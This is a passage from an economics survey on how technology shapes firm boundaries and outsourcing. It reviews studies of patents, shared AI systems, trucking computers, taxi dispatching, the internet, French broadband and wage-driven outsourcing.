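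The estimates come from comparing each firm with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything permanent about the firm or its industry. A 10% increase in patents raised the probability of outsourcing by 1.7 percentage points. Among firms that already outsourced, it raised the outsourced share of spending by only 0.18 points, and that estimate was weakly significant. Technological change seems to have mainly affected whether firms outsourced at all.

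The result on whether firms outsource held up with patents averaged over two or four years, with a different statistical model, and with controls for each firm's outsourcing in the previous year. A placebo test gave each firm the patents of a randomly chosen industry from the same broad sector. Across 500 random assignments, the relationship was insignificant 92% or 99% of the time, depending on the definition of the sectors. Labour costs, capacity use and market volatility, which are other common explanations for outsourcing, had no significant effect once the comparison was within firms.

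Bartel and colleagues checked whether asset specificity could explain the result by adding a measure of how many of an industry's inputs have no organised market or published price. The effect of patents hardly changed, but because this measure does not vary over time, they had to give up the comparison within firms. Industries with more specialised inputs also outsourced more, which contradicts transaction-cost theory but could fit the property-rights theory if the suppliers' investments matter most.

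This is good evidence that patents and outsourcing moved together, but weaker evidence that fixed costs were the reason. If fixed costs were the reason, large firms should respond less to technological change than small ones, because they can spread the cost of a machine over their own output. The estimated difference was in the predicted direction but was not statistically significant. The total sales of a firm's industry, which should matter under Stigler's theory, also had no significant effect in the comparison within firms.

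Langlois's alternative explanation, that patents indicate explicit knowledge, is also only partly ruled out. Permanent differences in codifiability between industries cannot explain the result, but the same result could appear if an industry's knowledge became easier to write down as its patents increased. The patent data are also coarse, because seven machinery industries share one set of patent counts and five electrical industries share another.

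The study also doesn't explain a general rise in outsourcing. The share of Spanish firms that outsourced jumped from 36% in 1990 to 48% in 1991 and then showed no clear upward trend, although the number of patents grew by more than two thirds. The estimate comes from differences in patent growth between industries.

### AI as a shared service

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, estimate how much spreading the cost could matter for computer vision (software that interprets images). They write the cost of a system as

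**c<sub>F</sub> + c<sub>D</sub>D + c<sub>T</sub>MT + c<sub>I</sub>I**

Here c<sub>F</sub> is the cost of the engineering team, D is the amount of training data, M is the size of the model, T is the number of training steps and I is the computing time needed to run the finished system. The other *c* terms are unit costs. For a given model, only the last term grows with the amount of work.

A firm compares the cost of automation with the wages it would save. Because the last few points of accuracy are disproportionately expensive, it may settle for a less accurate system and leave the harder decisions to people, which Li and colleagues call partial automation. When many firms share a system, they pay to develop it only once, and their combined wage savings can cover the cost. This makes more tasks worth automating and justifies a more accurate system.

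Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks in the American economy, such as inspecting luggage. If each firm had to develop its own systems, automation would be worthwhile for 10.8% of the work that computer vision could technically do, measured by pay. If all the firms in a narrowly defined industry shared a system, the figure would be 96.7%, and if the whole economy did, 99.6%. Almost all the gain comes from sharing within an industry, so a specialist would lose little by serving only the industry it knows well.

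These percentages come from a calibrated model rather than observed adoption, and even with sharing across the whole economy, the automated work would account for less than 4% of all American pay. The calculation assumes that one system suits every firm where people in the same occupation perform the same task. It leaves out the interface cost, which matters for hospitals with their own document types and billing checks. It also covers only systems that need extra training for each task. If a general-purpose model can do the work without that training, there is less fixed cost to share.

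A hospital that rents a shared model can still keep its coding in-house. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) describes how the supplier of such a model recovers its costs. The supplier pays once to train the model and then sells its use for more than each use costs to provide. Training is worthwhile if

**(price per use − cost per use) × expected lifetime use ≥ training cost**

with future use discounted to its present value. A model that cost $500 million to train and expects ten billion uses would need a margin of five cents on each. Customers pay according to how much work they do, so the training cost is a fixed cost for the supplier but not for them.

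A coding company can lose much of its advantage if an AI company spreads the system's cost over thousands of customers and charges by the record. In the example, the coding company could undercut the hospital because it spread that cost over 20 times as many records. With per-record pricing, a small hospital may pay much the same rate as a large coding company. The coding company then keeps an advantage only in the remaining fixed costs, such as adapting the model, training people to check it and keeping up with rule changes.

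### Who keeps the saving

These calculations assumed the specialist charges only what the work costs, which a specialist with no rivals has no reason to do. Stigler expected the first specialist in an industry to be a monopolist, but thought it could not charge more than its customers' own average cost of doing the work, because they would otherwise keep doing it themselves. He expected more suppliers to enter and compete as the industry grew.

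In the example, a monopolist could charge a hospital with an interface cost of $10 almost $40 a record for work that costs the monopolist $20. The hospital would still outsource the work, but the specialist would keep nearly the whole saving. The monopolist changes the firm boundary when it has to charge every hospital the same price. Suppose ten of the 20 hospitals have an interface cost of $5 and the other ten $25. At just under $25 a record, all 20 would buy, and the specialist's profit would be about $500,000 a year. At just under $45, only the first ten would buy, but the profit would be about $750,000. The specialist therefore chooses the higher price, and the other ten hospitals go on coding by hand. If competition had brought the price near $20, all 20 would have bought.

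The customers' own cost of doing the work may also be a weak limit on the supplier's price after a few years. A hospital that has dismissed its coders would have to recruit and train new ones before it could leave the supplier, so the supplier can raise its price by up to what that would cost. This is the hold-up problem again, and it arises even if the coding is completely standard.

High prices can bring work back into firms. Stigler's example was the Rhenish-Westphalian coal cartel in Germany, whose prices and inflexible terms led steel companies and even the cities of Cologne and Frankfurt to acquire their own mines. *Market size and vertical integration* (Elberfeld, 2002) models the general case, letting firms choose how to organise themselves. In the model, Stigler's prediction holds if new suppliers can enter freely and firms compete. If entry is restricted or suppliers collude, a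 larger market leads to more vertical integration. The break-even formula suggests that this is partly because growth takes more buyers past *q\**, while no new supplier arrives to bring down *p*.

Cheaper rivals do not always lower a supplier's price either. Zhang and colleagues model an expensive law firm competing with a cheaper one for two kinds of work. Suppose that when the expensive firm raises its price by $1, it loses about 2% of its work for loyal clients and 5% of its work for price-sensitive ones. If it has not adopted AI itself, its most profitable markup is one divided by the average of these rates, weighted by volume. With equal amounts of each kind of work, the markup is about $29. If AI improves the cheaper firm's service and price-sensitive work shrinks to a fifth of the expensive firm's total, the markup rises to about $38. The expensive firm does less work at a higher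 price because it has lost most of its price-sensitive work. This result depends on AI improving mainly the service that price-sensitive clients use.

A coding company may depend on a powerful supplier. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models a single AI provider that sets its prices before the firms that use its model set theirs. So far, competition among AI providers has been strong. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the price of a given level of large language model performance had fallen roughly a thousandfold, and that open-source models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones. Providers still have some room to set prices because their models differ. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that new models varied a lot in whether they took users from existing ones, and that many applications used several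 models at once. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, predicts that open-source rivals will lead closed providers to cut prices mainly for mid-range users, while those who value the models most stay with premium versions.

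## Monitoring and coordination: why computers moved trucking both ways

American trucking can show whether tools that make work easier to check help buyers of outside services more than managers of employees. From the late 1980s, trucking companies installed two kinds of on-board computer. One recorded how the driver had used the truck. The other also showed the office where the truck was and let the office and the driver exchange messages. *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (Baker and Hubbard, 2003) found that recording led companies to carry more goods in their own trucks, while location and messaging led them to hire outside carriers more.

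### Running a fleet or hiring a carrier

A shipper, such as a food manufacturer, can send goods in its own trucks or hire a carrier that hauls for many customers. In 1987 about half of American tractor-trailers were in shippers' own fleets. Baker and Hubbard visited both kinds of firm to find out how shippers chose.

Some drivers only drive, while others also unload the truck and sort and store the goods. These extra duties are useful for packaged food, and for chemicals, which only certified people may handle, but not for gravel, which the driver tips out. A driver with both jobs is harder to manage because the company knows how far he went and when he got back, but not how he divided his time. He can unload slowly and then speed between stops to make up the time.

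Few shippers have enough goods going both ways to fill a truck, so the return load usually has to come from another shipper. Carriers are good at finding these loads because they deal with many shippers and, as owners of the trucks, keep more of the gain from a good match. A shipper with its own fleet can use a broker, but the broker gains less from an especially good match. Finding a return load is also easier if the office knows when the truck will be free. Managers said they could predict the length of a simple delivery to within half an hour, but a delivery with many extra duties only to within two or three hours.

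Scheduling also causes trouble, because no practical contract can specify how long a truck should wait at a loading dock in every circumstance. The truck's owner therefore decides, as a residual control right. A shipper can order its own truck to wait, but it has to bargain if a carrier owns the truck. To strengthen their positions, the shipper looks for other carriers and the carrier looks for other customers, and both spend time and money doing so.

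Baker and Hubbard's model combines these features. Suppose each unit of effort spent looking for return loads is worth R if the driver only drives, and his other duties reduce this by D. Each unit of effort that a carrier spends looking for other customers adds B to the value of its fallback. For a given set of duties, the equations imply that the shipper should hire a carrier when

**R − D > B**

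The carrier searches twice as hard for return loads as a broker would, which adds (R − D)²/8 to the total value. But it also wastes B²/8 on finding alternatives that it doesn't use. If R is 10, D is 2 and B is 7, hiring a carrier is better, because the gain is 8 and the waste is about 6.1.

### Two kinds of on-board computer

The simpler device, a trip recorder, logs the truck's speed, sudden braking, idling and the length of each stop. In the period Baker and Hubbard studied, the driver handed over the data on a floppy disk or something similar at the end of the trip. The data came too late to help find the next load, but the company could see how the driver had divided his time between driving and unloading.

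The more advanced device, an electronic vehicle management system, collects the same information and sends it to the office during the trip, along with the truck's location. The office can also send the driver messages. Without one, a long-distance driver had to stop and find a telephone every three or four hours, often when neither side had any news. Hubbard's *Information, Decisions, and Productivity* found that by 1997 these systems had increased the loaded miles of adopters' trucks by 13%.

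A trip recorder makes it safer to give a driver more duties. If D rises from 2 to 4 in the example, R − D falls to 6 and the shipper should use its own truck. A tracking system has the same effect, but it also makes the search for loads more productive. If it raises R from 10 to 12 as well, R − D returns to 8 and hiring a carrier is better again.

Trip recorders should therefore move work to shippers' own fleets, but only for goods that drivers can usefully handle. Tracking systems have two opposite effects, so they should move less work to shippers' fleets and may move work to carriers instead.

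### What happened to shippers' fleets

Baker and Hubbard tested these predictions with the Truck Inventory and Use Surveys of 1987, 1992 and 1997, in which the Census Bureau asked the owners of randomly chosen trucks how they equipped and used them. The data cover about 72,000 tractor-trailers. Hardly any tractor-trailers had an on-board computer in 1987, but 19% did in 1992 and 34% in 1997.

The surveys did not follow individual trucks over time, so Baker and Hubbard grouped the trucks by home state, product, type of trailer and distance. One group, for example, consists of trucks based in New Jersey that haul chemicals long distances in tank trailers. The table shows the average share of trucks in shippers' own fleets, with the groups sorted by how many computers they gained in each period.

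| Computers gained | 1987 | 1992 | | 1992 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Few** | 54% | 54% | | 57% | 55% |
| **Many, mostly trip recorders** | 50% | 54% | | 50% | 54% |
| **Many, mostly tracking systems** | 33% | 32% | | 42% | 39% |

Groups that gained many trip recorders moved towards shippers' own fleets in both periods. Groups that gained many tracking systems moved slightly more towards carriers than groups that gained few computers.

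The main regression covers the 2,773 groups with trucks in all three surveys. Leaving out the control variables, it is

**change in carriers' share = −0.090 × change in share with any computer + 0.149 × change in share with a tracking system**

The first coefficient measures the effect of recording, which both devices do, and the second measures the additional effect of location tracking and messaging. Both coefficients are statistically significant. If 20% of a group's trucks get trip recorders, the shippers' share rises by about 2 percentage points. If those trucks later switch to tracking systems, the carriers' share rises by about 3 points.

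Moving 20% of trucks straight from no computer to a tracking system would raise the carriers' share by only 1.2 points, because the monitoring and coordination effects partly cancel out. A researcher who treated all on-board computers as one technology could easily have concluded that they had little effect on firm boundaries. Baker and Hubbard write that information technology led to both larger and smaller trucking firms.

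The best evidence for the explanation comes from comparing types of cargo. Trip recorders had no measurable effect on who owned the trucks that carried raw materials and bulky goods, but they moved hauls of processed food and mixed cargo, which drivers often unload by hand at shops, to shippers' own fleets. The estimate for petroleum and chemicals was similar, but statistically significant only after 1992. A general fashion for modern fleets would not explain why the effect depended on whether the driver could usefully unload. But the surveys didn't cover drivers' duties, so Baker and Hubbard could not check that trip recorders led companies to give drivers more to do.

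The results are also weaker for the earlier years. Between 1987 and 1992 the expected pattern appeared only on long hauls. On short hauls, recording was associated with greater use of carriers, contrary to the prediction. Baker and Hubbard note that organisations may take time to adjust to new technology. This explanation is plausible, but the study was not designed to test it.

The simpler estimates imply that computers caused about 1 percentage point of the 2.9-point fall in shippers' own share between 1992 and 1997. The effect is modest, but the share had been very stable before then. Even the deregulation of trucking around 1980 seems to have changed it by no more than 2 points.

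### Drivers who own their trucks

Trucking has a second boundary, between carriers and drivers. A carrier can employ a driver to drive its truck or hire an owner-operator, an independent driver who owns the truck. *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (Baker and Hubbard, 2004) studies how on-board computers affected this choice.

An owner-operator bears the cost of wear on the truck, so he has good reason to drive at a steady, moderate speed. An employee may prefer to drive fast and take a longer break, and before on-board computers the company could check little except whether he arrived on time. But owner-operators are harder to direct. An industry convention, "no forced dispatch", lets an owner-operator refuse a return load he dislikes and take his truck elsewhere. This makes planning harder for the company and gives the driver a reason to spend time looking for other loads to bargain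 with.

On-board computers let companies check how employees drive but do not stop owner-operators from refusing loads. Baker and Hubbard therefore expected fewer drivers to own their trucks. They expected the largest effect on long hauls, where a driver has the most opportunity to speed and then rest.

Between 1987 and 1992, the share of tractor-trailers with owner-operators fell from 14.6% to 10.1%. Among trucks that usually worked more than 200 miles from base, it fell from 21.1% to 13.9%. The share fell most in groups of trucks where computer use grew most. In the main estimates, a rise in computer use from zero to 20% of trucks reduced the owner-operator share by 8% of its original level overall, and by 15% on long hauls. Baker and Hubbard attribute between a quarter and a half of the decline to the computers.

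Computers also reduced driver ownership more for trailers that can usually pick up a return load than for livestock, logging, grain and dump trailers, which often come back empty. This fits the explanation, because a driver's right to refuse return loads matters little when such loads are rare.

Fuel use is a separate check on whether the computers changed how people drove. On long hauls, trucks with trip recorders travelled 0.29 miles further per gallon than trucks without them when employees drove, and 0.13 miles further when owner-operators did. Better maintenance could explain a gain for both groups, so Baker and Hubbard treat the difference of 0.16 as the effect on employees' driving. At the fuel price they assume, this would save $620 a year on a truck that travels 100,000 miles, more than the roughly $500 that a trip recorder cost. But the difference is significant only at the 10%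 level, and there was no such difference for tracking systems.

The ownership result also depends on the statistical method. The main estimates use only the 426 of 3,676 groups that had both kinds of driver in both years. A second method, which includes all the groups but adjusts the shares in small ones towards the average, gives similar results. A simpler regression on all the groups shows no significant overall effect. Baker and Hubbard argue that this regression understates the effect because nearly half the groups had no owner-operators in either year, so their share could not fall. Their argument is reasonable, but the size of the effect is still less certain than the main estimates suggest.

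### Which alternative the computer improves

Coase's and Williamson's theories seem to imply that firms should buy more from outside suppliers when contracts improve. But in the 2000 working paper version of their 2004 study, Baker and Hubbard recall Grossman and Hart's warning that the effect depends on what becomes contractible. When good driving became verifiable, companies hired fewer independent drivers and employed more. Citing the 2004 study as evidence that verifiable work moves to outside suppliers therefore reverses its result.

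The codifiability argument can still be right elsewhere, because a monitoring tool favours whichever arrangement it improves more. In the inequality p + G < c + K, a record of how a truck was driven greatly reduced K, the cost of managing an employee. It did little to reduce G, the cost of dealing with an owner-operator, because he already had good reason to look after his truck. Similarly, a shipper could already tell whether an outside carrier had delivered on time, since customers telephoned to complain when it hadn't. Drivers who also unloaded were harder to supervise, and they were more common in shippers' own fleets.

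The usual codifiability argument assumes that a firm can supervise its own staff reasonably well but cannot tell what an outsider has delivered. The model that Altindag and colleagues use for routine work also allows for the opposite case, and trucking seems to be an example of it.

Software that shows how coders divide their day between coding records and talking to doctors would mainly help a hospital manage its own coders. A cheaper way to audit finished codes would help the hospital more in dealing with an outside coding company than in managing its own coders, if its supervisors already catch most of their mistakes.

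Holmström and Milgrom's theory implies that better measurement makes it safer to use contractors with strong incentives, if the job stays the same. In Baker and Hubbard's account of trucking, better measurement changes the job, because a company can now ask a driver to unload as well as drive. The extra duties make return loads harder to plan, which weakens the carrier's main advantage.

### Companies chose which computers to buy

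Hubbard (2000), in *The Demand for Monitoring Technologies*, found that recording was most valuable where drivers' effort mattered and where the company wanted to prove to insurers what its drivers had done. In 1992, 8.8% of trucks in shippers' fleets had trip recorders and 5.8% had tracking systems, compared with 6.5% and 15.4% of carriers' trucks. The theory predicts this pattern, but it also means that ownership may have affected the choice of computer, as well as the computer affecting ownership.

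Baker and Hubbard compared changes within each group of trucks, which removed the influence of anything permanent, such as a product that always suits private fleets, but not of other changes that happened at the same time. For example, a shipper that reorganised its deliveries might have started to value tracking and, for separate reasons, decided to outsource.

To deal with this, the 2003 study also used differences in computer adoption that probably had little to do with ownership. For example, companies pay fuel tax according to the miles their trucks travel in each state, and an on-board computer reduces the paperwork, so trucks that often cross state lines have more reason to carry one. These estimates confirm that tracking systems as a whole moved work to carriers. But they are too imprecise to separate the effect of recording from that of location and messaging, the distinction that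 matters most here. The 2004 study used differences between products in a similar way, and the resulting estimates were somewhat larger than its main ones.

A rule that forced every company to install the same device would provide a better test. The United States later required truckers to log their working hours electronically, but research on the rule has concentrated on safety. One such study, MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, reports that compliance with the limits on working hours improved most among small carriers and owner-operators, because large carriers already used the devices. The device verified drivers' hours but did not make them drive more safely, and the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices* reports that the rule may have encouraged them to speed to cover more miles in the hours they could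 work.

### Taxi dispatching

Baker and Hubbard explain the coordination result with Friedrich Hayek's argument that markets are better than any central planner at using information scattered among many people. Technology that spreads such information should then help markets more than firms. Coase had expected the telephone to help firms more. Baker and Hubbard leave open whether their results apply outside trucking.

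Taxi companies provide a test. In the 1990s, some replaced radio dispatching with computers that matched cabs to passengers. Some drivers owned their cabs and paid a company for dispatching, while others rented cabs from the company and used its dispatching. Both groups usually paid a fixed fee and kept the fares, so the computers changed coordination but had little effect on monitoring.

Rawley and Simcoe (2012), in *Information Technology, Productivity, and Asset Ownership*, followed 244 American taxi companies from 1992 to 1997. The share of cabs owned by the companies fell in general, but it fell less at those that adopted computerised dispatching (from 86% to 69%) than at the others (from 91% to 62%). This difference of 12 percentage points favoured company ownership, whereas in trucking the coordination features had favoured outside carriers.

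Rawley and Simcoe explain this by drivers' skill. Suppose a driver can find a passenger by himself with probability *a*, and the dispatcher can find him one with probability *d*. Because the cab can take only one fare at a time, dispatching increases his chance of having a passenger by

**(1 − *a*) × *d***

If *d* is 0.5, a newcomer who would never find a passenger on their own gains 0.5, while an experienced driver with an *a* of 0.8 gains only 0.1, so the experienced driver will not pay much for better dispatching. The company earns more by buying cabs and renting them, with dispatching included, to drivers who need it.

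Rawley and Simcoe also tried to isolate differences in adoption that were unrelated to ownership. The resulting estimate of the effect was more than three times as large but much less precise. They warn that their result may not apply where technology helps skilled workers as much as unskilled ones.

Still, the taxi result suggests that better coordination does not always favour markets. Perhaps it moves work to whoever does the coordinating. For a shipper that was usually an outside carrier, and in the taxi business it was the company that owned the dispatching system. One of the two sets of estimates in the 2004 trucking study gives this idea some support. In it, location and messaging functions were associated with a move from owner-operators to employed drivers, so carriers may have gained work from owner-operators as well as from shippers.

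By the same logic, a system that shows which coders are free across 20 hospitals would help a coding company most, while one that shows which of a hospital's departments has a backlog would help the hospital's own coding office.

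## Internet access and the outsourcing of production and services

The internet's effect on firm boundaries is even harder to predict than that of on-board computers in trucking, because the internet made information easier to exchange with both colleagues and outsiders. In 1994, Brynjolfsson, Malone, Gurbaxani and Kambil made an early attempt to measure the overall effect of computers. They used the average size of firms in an industry to measure vertical integration, and found that firms tended to become smaller after their industry invested in computers. But a firm can shrink without buying more from outsiders, for example by automating work or losing customers. Later studies had data on what firms bought and sold, or on whom they employed.

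### Where American plants sent their output

Many manufacturers own plants at successive stages of production. One plant might make castings that a sister plant turns into pumps, while also selling castings to other pump makers. Forman and McElheran (2025), in *Production Chain Organization in the Digital Age*, call this mix "plural selling". They compared more than 5,600 American plants in 1992, before the commercial internet, and again in 2002. Plants that used the internet to coordinate with other firms sent a smaller share of their output to sister plants and sold more of it outside the firm.

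For each plant, they measured vertical integration as

**value shipped to sister plants for further processing / total value shipped**

According to a 2018 draft of the study, *Firm Organization in the Digital Age*, this share fell from 14% in 1992 to 12% in 2002. The share measures where goods go, not who owns the plants. Grossman and Hart define a firm only by the assets it owns, so by their definition a firm does not change when its plants stop supplying each other.

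Data on internet use came from a 1999 Census Bureau survey that asked plants whether they shared seven kinds of information over networks, including design specifications, order status, production schedules and inventory data. Forman and McElheran built an index of external use from the number of kinds a plant shared with customers and suppliers, and an index of internal use from the number it shared with other parts of its own company. They counted a plant only if it had internet technology, because older private networks could have affected firm boundaries for other reasons. Those networks often required a large investment in one relationship, and powerful customers sometimes forced suppliers to join them.

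Going from no external use to the maximum lowered the share sent to sister plants by about 6 percentage points, according to Forman and McElheran's online appendix. In the 2018 draft, a one-standard-deviation increase in external use lowered the share by about 8%, which would take it from 14% to just under 13%. Internal use had no statistically significant effect. The value of goods sent to sister plants also fell, so growth in outside sales does not explain the whole change.

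An earlier draft, *The Digital Reorganization of Firm Boundaries* (2013), covered about 2,500 plants and found the shift only where a plant shared information with both its customers and its suppliers, probably because errors grow as they pass along a supply chain. If a pump maker sees a small rise in demand and orders many more castings to be safe, the foundry may order even more metal. A foundry that can see the pump maker's actual sales avoids this mistake, and gains more if it can share the figures with its own supplier.

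Forman and McElheran used annual data to check whether the plants that adopted the internet were already turning to outside customers. Among plants that later reported external use, the share sent to sister plants did not fall significantly in 1993 and 1994, but it fell from 1995 onwards, when the commercial internet began to spread. Two years is a short period for detecting an earlier trend, but the result is some evidence against one.

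Forman and McElheran also looked for differences in internet use that were unrelated to where a plant wanted to send its goods, using the local cost of telecommunications, competitors' internet use, and the use of computer-aided design or engineering at the firm's other plants. With all three measures, the estimated fall in the share of output sent to sister plants was 33 percentage points, more than five times the original estimate. They conclude that the effect is causal and varies between plants. The direction is credible, but the size is a poor guide to the effect on the typical plant, which sent much less than 33% of its output to sister plants to begin with. Using telecommunications costs alone gives a fall of 112 points, which is impossible. Computer-aided design at sister plants could also change how well the plants work together, which would make it unsuitable for isolating the effect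 of internet use.

The effect was concentrated in plants that were selling both ways before the study began, and the main sample contained only these plants. When Forman and McElheran added other plants or combined plants into firms, the average effect disappeared.

| Sample | Effect of maximum external use on the share sent to sister plants |
|---|---|
| **Main sample, 1992 and 2002** | −6.0 points |
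| **About 20,000 plants, 2002 only** | −1.3 points (not significant) |
| **Plants from the main sample within that group** | −6.7 points |
| **About 2,200 firms, 2002 only** | +0.1 points (not significant) |
| **Firms made up entirely of plants from the main sample** | −9.1 points (significant at 10%) |

Part of this is arithmetic, because a plant that sends nothing to its sister plants cannot send less. A plant that already has outside customers can also serve more of them without setting up a new sales department. The change was especially strong at plants that were short of capacity, according to Mangus-Sharpe's *Research* (2024), a summary of the study from Cornell University. A foundry working at its limit has to make less for someone else before it can accept a new outside order.

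The study does not show whether sister plants replaced the goods they no longer received. The pump plant may have bought its castings from another foundry, which would be outsourcing, or it may have made fewer pumps.

### French towns before and after broadband

Broadband reached different parts of France in different years, which allows a cleaner comparison. In *Technological Change and Domestic Outsourcing*, Bergeaud, Malgouyres and colleagues (2025) found that firms in newly connected places spent more on outsourcing and employed a narrower range of occupations. The details below come from their 2021 working paper of the same title.

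The technology was ADSL, which sends data at high speed over ordinary copper telephone lines. A town could get it once France Télécom, the national operator, had upgraded the local telephone exchange. The company began the upgrades in 1999 but moved slowly at first, because it was in a debt crisis and did not know what prices the regulator would let it charge. After a government bailout in 2002, it promised to cover 90% of the population by the end of 2005. The last towns got broadband in 2007.

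France Télécom started with large, dense towns, where firms already spent more on outsourcing, so a simple comparison of towns with and without broadband would mislead. Bergeaud and colleagues instead used an event study, which lines up towns by the year broadband arrived and follows each one before and after. The comparison group consists of towns in the same *département* (an administrative district) that were still waiting, with an adjustment for population density. For each year after arrival, the effect is roughly

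**change in connected towns − change in similar towns still waiting**

They left out towns that already had broadband from the comparison group, because the effects in those towns might still have been growing.

This comparison works if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. They had followed similar trends before broadband arrived, and recent changes in a town's mix of industries barely predicted when it would get broadband. The data do not show which firms used the connection, so the estimates measure the effect of having access to it, which is probably smaller than the effect on firms that used it.

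Bergeaud and colleagues measured the range of occupations in a workplace with an index that sums the squares of each occupation's share of the wage bill. If production staff account for 60% of the wage bill and accountants and cleaners for 20% each, the index is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44. If the firm outsources its cleaning, the shares become 75% and 25%, and the index rises to about 0.63.

| Average across towns | Before broadband | Estimated increase |
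|---|---|---|
| **Outsourcing spending relative to the wage bill** | about 0.28 | 9% |
| **Concentration of occupations in a workplace** | about 0.38 | 1.6% |
| **Share of jobs that are in IT and consulting firms** | 1.7% | 16% |
| **Share of jobs that are in cleaning, security, driving and logistics firms** | 10% | 4.6% |
| **Share of IT specialists and consultants who work for such contractors** | 6.5% | 16% |
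| **Share of cleaners, guards, drivers and logistics workers who work for such contractors** | 18% | 12% |

The increases are percentages of the starting values, so the last one is only about 2 percentage points. The last two rows are the best evidence of outsourcing because they show that more of the people in a given group of occupations worked for specialists. Growth in the IT sector would not by itself show that work had left other firms, since broadband could have created new work for IT firms without any other firm giving up its own IT staff.

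Within existing workplaces, outsourcing spending rose by only about 3%, and the estimate was not quite statistically significant. Much of the change in spending therefore seems to have come from new firms that outsourced more than the firms they replaced. But the narrowing of occupations was about as large within existing workplaces as across whole towns. According to Bocconi University's summary of the published article, broadband also led to the creation of new contracting firms.

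Between 1997 and 2007, the share of IT specialists and consultants in France who worked for contractors rose from 17% to 27%, and the share of cleaners, guards, drivers and logistics workers who did so rose from 30% to 53%. Bergeaud and colleagues calculate that without broadband the 2007 shares would have been 4.9% and 6.6% lower. Broadband would therefore account for about 1.3 of the 10 percentage points for the first group and 3.5 of the 23 for the second, or roughly a seventh of each increase. The calculation ignores any effect of one town's broadband on firms elsewhere, which may be large because a contractor in a connected town can serve clients in towns without broadband.

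The timing also suggests that something other than broadband started the rise in outsourcing. Spending on outsourcing rose from 38% of the wage bill in 1997 to 44% in 2000, when only about a quarter of workers were in connected towns, and then levelled off. On these estimates, broadband kept that spending from falling afterwards.

### Buying production steps and business services

A manufacturer can also outsource part of its production process by supplying the design, and often the materials, to another plant that does the machining or assembly. In *Technology and Production Fragmentation*, Fort (2017) studied this practice in American manufacturing. According to Fort's 2016 working paper, 27% of plants bought such work mainly within the United States in 2007, and only 2% bought it mainly from abroad.

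Plants that used electronic networks to coordinate their shipments were 9.7 percentage points more likely to buy production steps than other plants in the same industry. Well-run plants may be more likely to do both, so Fort also followed a group of firms from 2002 to 2007. Those that started using networks became 3.1 percentage points more likely to buy production steps, after allowing for changes in their sales. This rules out consistently good management as the explanation. Fort acknowledges, however, that firms may have decided to send work out first and then bought the technology to manage it.

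The 2007 question covered work bought from other plants of the same company as well as from other companies, so the answers combine outsourcing with transfers inside the firm. The comparison over time mostly avoids this problem because it covers only single-plant firms, whose suppliers were almost certainly other companies.

Fort found that networks increased plants' likelihood of buying production steps more in industries that could easily put their designs into electronic form. She measured this ease by the share of an industry's plants that used computer-aided design and manufacturing software in 1999. Networks made plants about 7.5 percentage points more likely to buy production steps in a branch of clothing manufacture where 4% of plants used the software, and over 13 points more likely in semiconductor machinery, where 98% did. A gasket maker told her that the cost of communicating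 a design had fallen from "hundreds of dollars to cents". Customers used to fax drawings and explain them by telephone, but now they sent a file that went straight into the machine's software. A spring maker whose process could not use such files had seen no comparable saving.

This pattern is harder to explain by good management, because there is no obvious reason why management would matter more in industries that use design software. But the pattern was weaker in the data on single-plant firms, where it was significant only at the 10% level and lost significance after an adjustment for sales. Among plants that bought production steps, those with networks were more likely to buy mainly from abroad, but this difference was no greater in industries that used more design software.

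In *Outsourcing and Offshoring of Business Services*, Abramovsky and Griffith (2006) found that British firms that used more information and communication technology bought more services on the market and were more likely to buy them from abroad. In *ICT, Corporate Restructuring and Productivity*, they report that American industries selling services to other firms grew rapidly in the late 1990s, which suggested that many firms had begun to outsource such work. Britain followed later and to a lesser extent. Unlike the French data, the British data measure firms' actual use of technology. But firms choose how much technology to use, and large, productive firms may both buy more computers and outsource more. The British result is therefore mainly useful as a sign that the French pattern is not unique to France.

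### Outsourcing to pay lower wages

The main rival explanation, which has little to do with technology, is David Weil's 2014 account of the "fissured workplace", in which large companies contract out work that their own employees used to do. Goldschmidt and Schmieder (2017) found that outsourcing of cleaning, security, logistics and food services grew rapidly in Germany from the early 1990s. Wages in the outsourced jobs fell, mainly because workers lost the extra pay their former employers had given them. Dube and Kaplan (2010) found that American janitors and security guards also earned less when they worked for contractors.

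Profitable firms tend to share some of their gains with all their employees, so a firm can't easily get the same saving by cutting its own cleaners' wages. A cleaning contractor has less to share. In the inequality p + G < c + K, the contractor's price, p, is then lower than the in-house cost, c, because its workers are paid less. The firm can gain from outsourcing even if its interface cost, G, has not changed and the contractor is no better at cleaning.

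French wages fit this explanation for some workers. Cleaners, guards, drivers and logistics workers earned about €12 an hour at contractors, €13 in other services and €15 in manufacturing. A manufacturer could therefore save up to €3 an hour, less the contractor's margin and the interface cost. But IT specialists and consultants earned about €30 at contractors, compared with €25 in other services and €28 in manufacturing.

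These averages could reflect differences between the workers, so Bergeaud and colleagues also followed individuals who moved to a contractor from another kind of firm. The hourly wages of low-skill workers fell by about 4% immediately and were still 2% lower five years later. High-skill workers eventually earned about 4% more. The contrast remained when both groups were compared with similar workers who moved to firms other than contractors.

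The study counts any such move as outsourcing, however. A programmer who resigns to join a consulting firm for better pay is grouped with one whose employer closed their department. Bergeaud and colleagues suggest that high-skill moves may be voluntary and low-skill moves may not be, and they call the wage results suggestive. The results are better evidence of who gained from working for contractors than of what happens to workers whose employers outsource their jobs.

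The wage explanation and the broadband explanation can also both be true. In Bergeaud and colleagues' model, a firm has to raise wages to attract more staff. Suppose a hospital employs ten cleaners at €12 an hour and would have to pay €12.50 to attract an eleventh. If it has to give everyone the same rate, its wage bill rises from €120 to €137.50 an hour, so the eleventh cleaner costs €17.50. A contractor who charges €16 for an extra cleaner is cheaper. For each occupation, the model implies

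**s = λn<sup>1 + ρσ</sup>**

Here n is the number of in-house workers and s the number of contract workers. The term ρ measures how steeply wages rise as the firm hires, and σ measures how easily contract workers can replace in-house ones. Cheaper contractors increase λ. If λ stays the same and ρσ is 0.5, a firm that doubles its in-house cleaners will use about 2.8 times as many contract cleaners.

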